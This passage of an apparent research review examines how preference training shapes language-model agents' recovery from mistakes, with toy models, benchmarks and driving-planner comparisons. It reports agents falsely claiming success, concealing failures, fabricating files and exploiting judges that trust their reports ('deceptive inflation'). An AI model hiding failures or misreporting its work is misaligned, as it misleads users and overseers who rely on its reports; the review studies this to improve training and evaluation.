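A reward model fitted in the usual way learns G_obs instead of G, so training produces the agent that looks best to the judge. Lang and colleagues show that the same applies to DPO.

In the toy task, suppose the judge reads only the final message and suspects with probability p that a report of a clean success is false. F's apparent return is then

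6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p.

If an honest version of R describes the mistake and the repair, and the judge believes it, its apparent return is 4. The judge therefore prefers F to honest R unless p is above 20%. An agent that fails as F does but admits it has an apparent return of −4, so it loses to F unless the judge is certain that F's report is false.

R can also gain by repairing its mistake but reporting a clean success. Its apparent return then goes from 4 to 6 − 10p, which is higher whenever p is below 20%. Judges who trust agents' reports therefore encourage agents to hide even the mistakes they have fixed.

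Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can go wrong. Let the overestimation error be the amount by which a policy's runs look better than they are, on average, and the underestimation error the amount by which they look worse. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if its overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the judge;
- overjustification if its underestimation error is lower and its true return is also lower, because it gave up some real value to make a good impression.

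They prove that if a policy looks best without being best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a lower true return than the best policy but a higher apparent return, so it must have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

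Their main example is an agent that installs software while the judge reads a log. The agent can use a normal command, which records any error, or one that hides errors. A visible failure costs 5 points and a hidden one costs 5 + r, where r is the extra harm from hiding it. Not attempting the installation costs nothing. If the log says nothing about the installation, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. With a suspicion p that it hid one, silence looks like a loss of p(5 + r), so hiding the error looks better than showing it whenever

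p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the agent gains from hiding a failure unless the judge is more than 83% sure that the silence hid one. In a simulation, the trained agent switched commands exactly where the formula predicted.

Making judges more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. If the installation will probably fail, the best choice is to skip it, but a suspicious judge may take the silent log as evidence of a hidden failure. Training then leads the agent to attempt the installation anyway so that the log shows an attempt, a behavior called overjustification. Similarly, an agent that has repaired a mistake might waste steps repeatedly checking the repair to reassure the judge.

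If engineers know what the judge believes, they can account for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where the standard method had failed, and this approach found the best policy in three. In the fourth, several reward functions would have produced the same choices, so the labels couldn't identify the right one. Working out what real judges believe would also be difficult. Lang and colleagues don't address agents that describe their own results, but the toy example suggests that the same reasoning applies if the judge treats the agent's report as another observation.

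### What agents report when they fail

False reports of success are common in recent tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families in τ²-bench, which checks the final state of a database. Agents claimed success in their last message in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. There, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may discourage false claims. But only one set of tasks works this way, so other differences could explain the low rate.

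These figures suggest roughly how suspicious a judge should be. If all the successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of such claims were false in the airline tasks and 12% in the retail tasks. A judge who expected false claims at those rates would be below the toy task's 20% threshold and would still favour F over an honest R. Knowing how often agents make false claims is therefore not enough if the judge can't check the claim in question.

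Some false reports are blatant. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries while cleaning up an email account. It deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted all eligible threads. *DecepEval* (2026) describes an agent that knew a software defect remained but overstated its progress after a warning that an honest report would be penalised. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that agents built on 11 popular models typically concealed failures, for example by guessing results or fabricating files. Changing the prompt reduced this only to a limited extent.

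Human ratings can miss these failures completely. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so satisfaction was essentially unrelated to success. One conversation scored 4.6 out of 7 even though it was cut off in the middle of the task.

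These raters agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.79. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee useful labels, because people may agree on an impression that has little to do with the outcome. However, the raters scored qualities such as satisfaction, clarity and helpfulness, and weren't asked whether the agent had completed the task. They might have done better if asked that directly and shown the evidence.

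Bodhwani and colleagues' results for language-model judges support this. One judge received the tool calls and the customer's goal, with instructions to put policy compliance and resolving the task first. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations in that larger sample. Another judge received neither the tool calls nor the goal and rated only how the conversation felt. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 33% had failed. The judges had different questions and different evidence, so this comparison can't show how much each difference affected the results.

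A judge with the full record of a run can still fail to tell whether the agent succeeded. Advani gave complete runs to five language models and asked whether the agent had finished the task. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a real success above a false one, never exceeded 0.65, even when they also had the exact requirements of the task. Guessing would give 0.5. The models gave higher completion scores to runs with confident closing language, whether or not the agent had succeeded. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, so the runs contained clues that the judges weren't using.

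An honest recovery also requires the agent to mention its mistake, which most agents rarely do. In *SecondChance*, agents took over customer-service conversations that already contained an error. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%, even when the researchers had told it where the error was.

An agent can also admit a mistake without repairing it. With a repair plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of runs but corrected it in none of them. A judge who rewarded candour alone would overrate these runs. For these tasks, *SecondChance* counts a recovery as complete only if the agent corrects the error, tells the user and achieves the user's goal without making false claims or breaking the rules. People could apply a similar standard when labelling preferences, but they would need to see the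 final state of the customer's account as well as the conversation.

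## How preference training changes what agents do after a mistake

Without training aimed at recovery, agents correct few of their mistakes. Li and Cai (2026) measured this in *ReflectPO* using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model attempted tasks from BFCL-v3, a test of calling software functions over several turns, and from τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then marked every step that contained an explicit error and judged whether the agent later corrected it.

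| Benchmark | Runs with an error | Steps with an error | Erroneous steps later repaired | Runs with errors in which the agent repaired them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 | 79.4% | 16.3% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| τ²-Bench | 96.0% | 28.7% | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| Both | 83.7% | 19.5% | 18.7% | 14.2% |

Overall, the agent repaired 18.74% of its erroneous steps. The rate was similar on both benchmarks, but complete repairs were much rarer on τ²-Bench, where errors are more frequent. If the agent repaired each error independently 17.5% of the time, a run with two errors would have a 3% chance of a complete repair.

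These rates are not directly comparable with the seemingly much better result in Zhao and colleagues' study of coding agents, where 71% of the successful runs included a recovery. Li and Cai counted errors in all runs, and their agent is small.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on task rewards, using the Reinforce++ algorithm, reduced the number of errors the agent made and raised its overall score from 39.6 to 41.3, but its recovery rates hardly changed. A higher success rate from a clean start is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to recover.

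ReflectPO, Li and Cai's own method, also uses task rewards instead of preferences, but it trains on repairs directly. It looks for runs that began identically and ended differently, and for runs in which the agent repeated itself. A stronger model writes a hint about what went wrong, and the agent continues with that hint from a saved state after the mistake. If the original run earned a reward of r and the new one earns r′, every action in the continuation gets the advantage

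clip( (r′ − r) / σ, −1, 1 ),

where σ measures the spread of action advantages in the training batch and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. The update leaves out the steps before the restart, so a successful repair doesn't reinforce the mistake. It also removes the hint, so the agent has to learn to make the repair without one. This is much like comparing R with F in the toy task, with task rewards in place of a judge.

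Even with reliable rewards and practice in the right states, ReflectPO raised the share of errors repaired by only 2.5 points over Reinforce++, and complete repairs by 2.7 points. If the repair rate stayed near 18.7% under Reinforce++, the ReflectPO agent still failed to repair almost four errors in five. Its overall score reached 45.4, so much of the improvement probably came from making fewer errors.

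### One reward model, different starting states

Lim and colleagues tested how a preference-trained reward model affects an agent's recovery from mistakes. Their agent was Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots. They rewarded it with one of the UI-Genie reward models that had ranked recovery actions in AndroidFlux no better than chance, and they kept that reward model fixed throughout.

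The training was offline. For each recorded situation, the agent proposed eight actions and the reward model scored them, but nothing carried them out. If rᵢ is the score of candidate i, its win share and advantage are

Bᵢ = (number of candidates j with rⱼ ≤ rᵢ) / 8 and Aᵢ = Bᵢ − (average B in the group).

Only the candidates' ranking matters, so when eight candidates have different scores, the best gets +0.44 and the worst gets −0.44, whether they are all sensible or all ignore the mistake.

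Every training run used 2,400 samples, but the source of the samples differed between runs. Ordinary samples came from UI-Genie's preference data. Error-state samples showed the agent a situation just after the first error in a recorded run, and pre-error samples showed it the situation one step earlier, when it could still avoid the error. Each trained agent then attempted the same 65 phone-app tasks twice, once from a clean start and once from just after an error. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

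| Training samples | Clean start | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 (20.0%) | 14 (21.5%) |
| Ordinary only | 15 (23.1%) | 11 (16.9%) |
| Error states only | 12 (18.5%) | 20 (30.8%) |
| 75% ordinary, 25% error | 15 (23.1%) | 16 (24.6%) |
| 50% ordinary, 25% error, 25% pre-error | 19 (29.2%) | 14 (21.5%) |
| 50% ordinary, 35% error, 15% pre-error | 17 (26.2%) | 17 (26.2%) |
| 40% ordinary, 35% error, 25% pre-error | 18 (27.7%) | 17 (26.2%) |

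Compared with the untrained agent, the agent trained on ordinary preference data completed two more tasks from a clean start but three fewer after an error. The agent trained only on error states completed one fewer from a clean start but six more after an error. The agent trained on the last mix had the best average, completing five more from a clean start and three more after an error. Each task accounts for about 1.5 percentage points.

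Several of these differences are too small to mean much. Lim and colleagues trained each version only once. In an earlier version of the experiment, changing only the random seed changed the number of completed tasks by two from a clean start and by four after an error. The untrained model completed between 12 and 15 of the 65 error-state tasks across four repeated tests. The loss of three tasks therefore doesn't show that ordinary preference data harms recovery.

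The nine-task gap between ordinary data and error states is more convincing. If the two results were independent samples, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, though this estimate doesn't account for variation between training runs. All five versions that included error states also completed more tasks in total than the ordinary-data version, but these five results aren't independent, because they share a single comparison run and many of the same training samples.

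Training with the same reward model, algorithm and number of samples gave opposite results depending on which states the agent practised in. If this is replicated with more seeds, it supports the view that agents need practice in error states. The reward may matter too, but nobody tested this by varying the reward while holding the states fixed.

Pre-error states seem to help with clean starts rather than with recovery. Replacing a third of the ordinary samples in the 75–25 mix with pre-error samples raised clean-start success from 15 tasks to 19, while success after an error fell from 16 to 14. The changes are small, but they make sense because pre-error states let the agent practise avoiding a mistake, which is most useful when it hasn't made one yet.

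### How a poor judge might still help

Surprisingly, this reward model improved recovery despite its poor results in AndroidFlux. This may be because the test was harder than judging the agent's attempts during training. Many of the test pairs were hard to rank, whereas a 4-billion-parameter agent's eight attempts may include obviously misplaced taps, like the artificial errors the reward model had learned to spot.

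Some of the improvement may also have come from rules rather than the preference scores. An answer that the software couldn't read as an action received a win share of zero. So did a declaration that the task was over, unless a label showed that the agent had already reached the goal. Gemini Flash 3.8 had supplied these labels for the error states in advance. The second rule directly penalises a false report like F's, so an agent could recover more often just because it learned not to stop too soon.

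Familiarity with the apps is a third possibility. The error-state data cover 90 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, so at least 39 of the 65 test tasks also appear in the training data, though with different details such as names or dates. But familiarity should also have helped from a clean start, where the agent trained only on error states did slightly worse. Training a version with the same samples and rules but random scores would show how much the preferences contributed.

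The average win share rose by similar amounts during training in every version, including the one that recovered worst, so none of this would have been visible in the training curves. Ties count as wins, so eight identical proposals all get a win share of 1, and the average can rise just because the agent's proposals become more alike. The reward model's raw scores were more informative, because they levelled off and then fell when the agent trained only on ordinary data but kept rising in most of the other versions.

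### Pairing an action with one that changes the result

If training ranks whatever the agent proposes, what the agent learns depends largely on chance. A more deliberate method is to find a step that mattered and build a preference pair there. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with runs that the agent failed. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them and the agent's own action from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65.

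The agent then takes the alternative action and continues on its own. If it succeeds, the alternative becomes the preferred action and the original the rejected one. DPO trains the agent on this pair of single actions, which share the same history. The preferred action comes from a stronger model, but the agent has shown it can finish the task after taking it.

This method could produce two useful pairs from F in the toy task, because correcting either of two steps would lead to success. One pair would set F's wrong second step against a right one, which teaches the agent to avoid the mistake. The other would set F's third step, which ignores the mistake, against the undo, which teaches the agent to repair it. Li and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs are of each kind. They sorted some of the critical steps by type of error but had no category for missed repairs. The largest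 groups were poor tool calls (26%) and faulty reasoning (25%).

Verifying the pairs made training more effective. On GAIA-Text-103, a set of 103 research questions, training on 671 verified pairs raised the agent's accuracy from 35.9% to 49.5%, while training on 4,126 unverified pairs raised it only to 43.6%. ETO, which compares whole runs, reached 38.9%. Only about one in six of the pairs suggested by the judge's scores passed verification, so a step that looks like an improvement often doesn't rescue the run.

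A successful continuation doesn't prove that the new action caused the success. The agent might have succeeded on a second try with its original action, especially if it chooses actions partly at random. Rerunning the original action from the same state would show how often it succeeds. The better results from verified pairs suggest that the pairs contain real information, but some pairs probably reflect luck.

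All the tests of this method began from clean starts, so the 14-point improvement on GAIA can't stand as evidence about recovery.

### Adding a mistake to the history

Chen and Yuille build the basic preference pair in Agentic-DPO from an expert's run. The preferred action is what the expert did in a given state. The rejected action is the most likely one that differs from the expert's among up to four samples from the agent. To create what they call a recovery context, they insert an earlier wrong action and its result into the history before that state.

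In one example, the agent has found a customer's ID and should look up an order. The altered history adds a call to a product-search tool, which returns no results. In the next message, the expert notes that the call failed and then looks up the order, which is the correct action with or without the inserted mistake.

This is a limited kind of recovery because the mistaken call changed no data, so the agent had nothing to undo. The agent also received an error message telling it that the call had failed. The equivalent in the toy task would be a wrong step that wastes a move but leaves the agent where it was. An agent could learn from such examples to continue after a failed call, but they don't show how to undo a mistake, such as by cancelling an order or restoring a file.

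For the ablation, Chen and Yuille repeated the training without the recovery contexts. They used a different measure, StableToolBench, which tests how well agents choose and call tools, and ran it both in its normal form and with altered prompts.

| Model | Recovery contexts | Normal prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | yes | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | no | 89.2% | 78.5% |
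| Gemma3-4B | yes | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | no | 76.1% | 65.3% |

The contexts improved accuracy on altered prompts by 7 points or more, averaged over three training runs. The alterations included new tool names, missing descriptions and irrelevant extra tools, but none placed a mistake in the agent's history. Varied histories probably make an agent less dependent on the exact wording of its prompt. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method builds pairs only at states in the expert's data, so it can't find the states that the agent's own mistakes would lead to.

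### Correcting a wrong action as soon as it appears

In *STeCa*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the agent's real mistakes and tested recovery directly. Their agents worked in ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another simulation of household tasks. They estimated the chance of success after each action from five continuations, and counted an action as wrong if this chance was lower than after the expert's previous action.

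GPT-4o then wrote a thought identifying the action as wrong and leading to the expert's action for that step, followed by the rest of the expert's run. In one of the paper's test examples, an agent has to find two pans. It sees one in cabinet 2 but moves on to cabinet 3 without taking it. The trained agent then identifies its mistake, takes the pan from cabinet 2, and completes the task. Agents trained by two other methods keep searching and fail.

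Joining the expert's remaining steps to the agent's mistake works when the mistake doesn't disrupt the rest of the plan, as is usually the case when the agent goes to the wrong cabinet. This method wouldn't work in the toy task, because after the wrong second step, the expert's three remaining steps would leave the agent one step short of the goal. The correction would also have to include a step that undoes the mistake, which the expert never had to take.

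The main version of STeCa isn't preference training. It raises the probability of each corrected continuation, with a weight of

1 + η d,

where d is the distance between the corrected continuation and the agent's original one, and η sets how much this distance counts. Corrections of larger deviations therefore get more weight, but nothing pushes down the original continuation.

Wang and colleagues also tried a variant with DPO. Average success over four sets of tasks was 69.6% with plain imitation of the collected data, 70.0% with DPO and 70.9% with the weights, all more than 6 points above imitation of expert runs alone. Most of the gain therefore came from the new training examples, and turning them into preferences added very little.

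Wang and colleagues tested recovery by placing agents in situations just after a wrong action and letting them continue. On unfamiliar VirtualHome tasks, STeCa's success rate was 14.8% higher in relative terms than that of Iterative Step-level Process Refinement (IPR), which applies DPO to whole runs and to continuations from individual steps. When the wrong action was removed from the history, STeCa's success rate barely changed, while the other methods' rates changed a lot. This is good evidence that STeCa's training made agents less vulnerable to an existing mistake.

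The results on familiar tasks are less informative because that test set came from the data used for training. The results on unfamiliar tasks show that training on preferences between steps isn't enough to match an agent that has seen corrections of its own mistakes. We can't conclude from them that imitation teaches recovery better than preferences do, because they compare two full methods with different training data. The DPO variant would have made a much closer comparison, but the recovery results cover only the main version.

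UI-TARS (2025), a family of models for operating graphical interfaces, also paired wrong actions with corrections. Lim and colleagues tested an early version, UI-TARS-1.0-7B-SFT, which completed 13 of 80 tasks from a clean start and the same number after an error. The "SFT" in its name stands for supervised fine-tuning, so this result provides little evidence about training on preference pairs.

### Automatic labels and human preferences

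None of the experiments by Lim and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Chen and Yuille, or Wang and colleagues trained an agent on people's choices between two repairs. The UI-Genie labels came from rules and artificial errors. In Critical Step Optimization, a language model picked the candidates and the task's outcome determined which to keep. Agentic-DPO assumes that the expert's action is better than the agent's, and STeCa relies on sampled continuations and GPT-4o.

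People contributed in other ways. Experts checked the errors in the 65 AndroidFlux test cases, and online workers wrote the household plans in VirtualHome. But this work doesn't show how they would weigh a slow, thorough repair against a quick, partial one.

These experiments therefore can't settle whether people judge by partial return or by regret. Critical Step Optimization labels an action good if the current agent goes on to succeed after it, a rule that people may not share. This resembles the judge proposed by Dandekar and colleagues, who values a state by what the agent is likely to do next. However, like other pass-or-fail checks, the rule ignores hidden drawbacks and can't rank two successful repairs.

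Automatic labels make the task easier in some respects than human labels would, because a confident report doesn't affect a check of the final answer, and the check avoids the disagreement between judges in the harm-recovery study. But human labels could train behavior that a success check can't, such as telling the user about a mistake or avoiding a repair that causes new harm.

The harm-recovery study used people's preferences only to pick among written plans. These preferences changed which repair the agent attempted, but its ability to carry out that repair came from earlier training.

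## Whether training helps more with feedback than without

After training, an agent can be worse at choosing single actions and still finish more tasks if it has become better at repairing its mistakes. A live test detects both changes, but open-loop scoring on clean recordings detects only the worse choices.

In the toy task, suppose an agent takes the wrong second step with probability e. It then repairs the mistake with probability p and otherwise ends like F, the attempt that carries on and reports success. It reaches the goal with probability

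1 − e(1 − p).

The table shows what happens if training raises e from 20% to 30% but also raises p from 20% to 80%.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right second step on a clean recording | 80% | 70% |
| Success with six steps allowed | 84% | 94% |
| Success with four steps allowed | 80% | 70% |
| Average return with six steps allowed | 4.32 | 4.92 |

A run in which the agent makes a mistake and repairs it needs six steps, so with a limit of four, any mistake makes the run fail and the success rate falls to 1 − e. The success rate also falls to 1 − e if the mistake can't be undone, however many steps remain.

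### Worse choices, better repairs

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurement of this pattern in language-model agents. It compares Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training, with the final task result as the reward. The training used no preference labels comparing runs, so the experiment bears on preference training only by analogy.

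They used two tasks in which they could score single actions reliably. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which unit tests fail, and can revise the program for up to ten turns. In FrozenLake, it crosses a grid with holes in it. They collected states from runs of both versions of the agent and had each version propose 16 actions in every state. A program's score was the share of unit tests it passed, and a move's score was its exact value assuming perfect play afterwards. To create error states, they inserted a bad action just before the test.

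| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained agent's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success from error states, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success from error states, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

On average across all states, the trained agent's actions were no better than the untrained agent's, and if anything slightly worse. The trained agent did better after mistakes and late in the runs.

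The inserted mistakes are artificial. In FrozenLake they were random moves away from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT a small model damaged a working draft. Zhu and colleagues call them proxies for error states. A smaller test used real mistakes from BFCL. These were 191 failed tool calls, about half from each version of the agent. The untrained agent corrected 27.2% of them with its next action, and the trained agent corrected 41.4%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but failed calls are among the easier errors to notice.

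This seems to conflict with Li and Cai, who found, partly on the same benchmark, that ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed how often an agent repaired its errors. The two results may be compatible, because Li and Cai counted repairs in each agent's own runs, whereas Zhu and colleagues put both agents in the same states. If training removes the easy errors, the remaining ones are harder to repair, so the repair rate in an agent's own runs can stay flat even though the agent has become better at repairing any given error. The studies also used different algorithms and training data, so this is only one possible explanation.

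During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average task reward rose by 0.331, while the average score for single actions fell by 0.097. The single-action scores came from 512 fixed states, all taken from the untrained agent's runs on other tasks. The trained agent may rarely reach some of those states, so the decline could overstate how much worse its choices are in practice.

The decline may not be a defect in this environment. A weak first draft uses only one turn and brings back useful test results, and a program that passes on the tenth turn gets the same reward as one that passes on the first. In the toy example, this corresponds to giving equal rewards to C, the clean run, and R, the run with a repair. If people preferred C to R, their preferences would give the agent a reason to get its early steps right. Preference training might therefore avoid the decline, or it might discourage repairs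 along with mistakes, as C–R pairs can. Zhu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which would happen.

They also looked for a mechanism by comparing probabilities on Terminal-Bench. The untrained model gave the trained agent's actions an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20, not much above the 10.25 for its own. But for complete successful runs by the trained agent, the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the untrained model's was about 228, compared with 26 for successful runs by the untrained agent. They suggest that training makes the agent better at combining actions that were already plausible under the untrained model. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the log-ratio covers the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and a model's own runs are on average more probable under that model than under any other.

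### When the agent runs out of turns

If training mostly improves repairs, its benefit should shrink when the agent has little time to make them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of turns and telling the agent in its prompt how many remained. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with the full number. The mixed-limit version is one of their remedies.

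| Task | Turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with mixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 100% | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL-v3 | 25% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| BFCL-v3 | 100% | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
| InterCode-SQL | 100% | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

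The GRPO agent scored higher than the untrained agent on all four tasks when it could use all its turns. When it was limited to a quarter of those turns, it scored lower on all four, by 11 points on DeepCoder-MT. Some FrozenLake and BFCL problems can't be finished in so few turns, but an agent can in principle solve any of the coding problems with its first submission, so impossible problems don't explain the lower coding score.

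This supports the idea that training helps more when the agent can react to results, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback, because a shorter limit takes away working time as well as information. A cleaner comparison would give the agent the same number of turns and hide the results of its actions.

To fix the weakness under tight limits, Zhu and colleagues first tried scoring each step. On FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of every move largely removed it, as did GiGPO, an algorithm that compares actions taken from the same recurring state. On BFCL, where exact values don't exist and states seldom recur, step-level methods did about as well as plain GRPO. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to score each action from 0 to 10 didn't provide consistently good rewards. Step scores can help, but only if they're accurate, and accurate scores are hard to get on realistic tasks.

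The second remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the final-result reward and varies the turn limit during training from 10% to 100% of the maximum. Across two model sizes and three algorithms, it beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points when the agent had a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. With the full number of turns, it did no worse on average. The agent's individual actions also improved, presumably because a poor early choice is more likely to make the agent fail the task when the limit is tight.

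However, BudgetMix penalizes mistakes by the number of turns they use, which is a poor measure of harm. A mistyped search and a deleted database may each take one turn. Zhu and colleagues warn that relying on repairs is especially risky in financial and database work, where some actions are irreversible. An agent that has learned to try something and see what happens could pass every final-result test, but this habit is safe only if the first try does no lasting damage. Training for such tasks would need a reward that depends on the damage, or a rule that makes the agent ask before it acts.

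### How well clean starts predict recovery

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) gave early evidence that agents that do well from a clean start don't always recover well, which is a reason to test recovery separately. Letta, a company that builds agents, had the small model GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the failed attempts. Five stronger models then took over the machines in the state those attempts had left them.

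The models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% when taking over. The drop is probably due in part to the choice of tasks, since tasks that GPT-4o mini failed are likely to be harder than average. The rankings also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet came first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start and came first in recovery.

Letta also varied what the new agent knew about the failed attempt. Agents did worse with a summary of the earlier actions than with the changed machine alone, and worst with the full history. So information about a failure doesn't automatically help, and a long record of bad decisions can mislead an agent. Letta concludes that recovery is uncorrelated with ordinary problem-solving, but results from five models, all from 2025, can't establish that. The conference abstract of *Recovery-Bench* more cautiously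 describes recovery as a distinct measure of ability.

AndroidFlux allows a better check because it covers many more agents. Lim and colleagues report both scores for each of 32 agents on the same 80 phone tasks, one from a clean start and one from just after another run's first error. The table shows how many tasks some of these agents completed.

| Agent | Clean start | After an error |
|---|---|---|
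| MobileRun, using Gemini Flash 3.0 | 63 | 54 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, with reasoning | 50 | 30 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 43 | 21 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 41 | 43 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 32 | 22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 34 |

Lim and colleagues say the two scores correlate only partially. Across all 32 agents the correlation is fairly strong, at about 0.8, but it comes mostly from the difference between weak agents and good ones. Among the twelve agents that completed between 40 and 53 tasks from a clean start, it is close to zero. GUI-Owl-32B and Gemini Flash 3.8 are nearly level from a clean start, but after an error one completes twice as many tasks as the other, a gap of 22. Repeated runs of the same agent differ by at most seven tasks, too few to explain that gap. A clean-start score can therefore rule out very weak agents but is a poor way to choose between good ones.

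An agent that starts after an error also inherits the earlier run's progress, so starting there isn't always harder. To isolate the effect of the error, Lim and colleagues compared starts just before and just after it. Avoiding the error raised success by 8.8 points when the error came within the first three steps, and by 3.4 points when it came after seven or more.

How well an agent recovers from other agents' mistakes may also be a poor guide to how well it recovers from its own. Qwen3-VL-4B recovered from 47% of Gemini Flash 3.0's errors but from none of its own nine. Nine cases are very few, but the pattern is plausible because whatever led the agent into an error may also stop it from working out how to recover.

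The type of training also seems to matter. When Lim and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra reason before each action, its success after an error rose from 27.5% to 45.0%. The same change lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's success from 41.3% to 27.5%. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on interface tasks, which they say GPT-5.6 Terra has had and Gemini Flash 3.0 has not. Only two of the six models they compared had that training, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

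*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports contrary evidence. One web agent recovered from about 36% of its departures from a human's route and completed 38.4% of its tasks, while another recovered from 31% and completed 36.3%. But the recovery rates are percentages of departures and the completion rates are percentages of tasks, so their closeness may be a coincidence. Two agents are also too few to show that one rate predicts the other.

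### Driving planners

Driving research often scores the same system both open-loop and closed-loop. A planner looks at camera images and proposes a path for the next few seconds. The usual open-loop score is the average distance between that path and the one a human driver took. In closed-loop tests, a simulated car follows the path, and the planner plans again from wherever the car ends up.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested in both open loop and closed loop. Across seven planners, distance from the human path barely predicted closed-loop performance. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but its listed figures give about −0.14, and neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few planners. An open-loop score based on safety, comfort and progress instead of distance predicted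 closed-loop performance much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. SafeDrive, the planner with the best safety scores, still fell from third place in open loop to fifth in closed loop, probably because the closed-loop test penalises driving too slowly.

An open-loop score can correlate highly with closed-loop scores across planners and still be unreliable for approving a new version of one planner. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), twelve updated versions of a planner all had lower closed-loop scores than the original, but a check based on distance from the recorded path would have approved six of them. Some of the closed-loop losses were too small to be certain of.

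Closed-loop scores can also improve without learning. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, left a planner unchanged and added software that adjusts its paths and controls the braking. The driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9. Researchers who credit a closed-loop gain to training therefore have to keep the rest of the system the same.

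### Planners trained on preferences

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing this question, because it trains a planner partly on preference pairs and tests it both with and without feedback. An expert program monitors the planner's driving in simulation and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs greatly from the planner's. In each pair, the expert's action is preferred over the planner's most likely action. Both actions start from the same state, reached by the planner's own driving, so the pairs resemble the comparison of R with F. Training alternates between DAgger, which imitates the expert in those states, and a variant of DPO.

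After four rounds, the share of routes that the car completed on time and without violations rose from 25.4% to 40.8%, which is about 34 more routes out of 220. The open-loop error got slightly worse, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so an evaluation that used only the recordings would have missed the improvement.

A separate comparison shows what each part contributed in a single round.

| Training after the first imitation stage | Routes completed without violations | Driving score |
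|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 61.8 |
| DAgger | 29.8% | 63.6 |
| DPO variant | 33.2% | 63.4 |
| DAgger, then DPO variant | 34.9% | 65.9 |

Adding preferences to DAgger raised route completion by 5 points, or about 11 routes. Liu and colleagues think this is because imitation makes the expert's action more likely but doesn't do enough to suppress the planner's bad one. That is plausible, but the preference stage also made ten passes through its data, compared with one for DAgger, so some of the gain may come from extra training on the takeovers. Liu and colleagues report the open-loop error only before and after the whole process, so the effect of the preference stage on the gap is unknown. The "expert" is a set of rules with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic, so the experiment contains no human preferences.

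*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a planner from Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses human ratings in training. The ratings come from *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of rare and difficult driving scenes in which people rated several possible paths. The planner's path gets the rating of the closest rated path that is similar enough. This credits a good path that the recorded driver didn't take, but the score is still open-loop. *WOD-E2E* reports that realistic sensor simulation would have cost too much.

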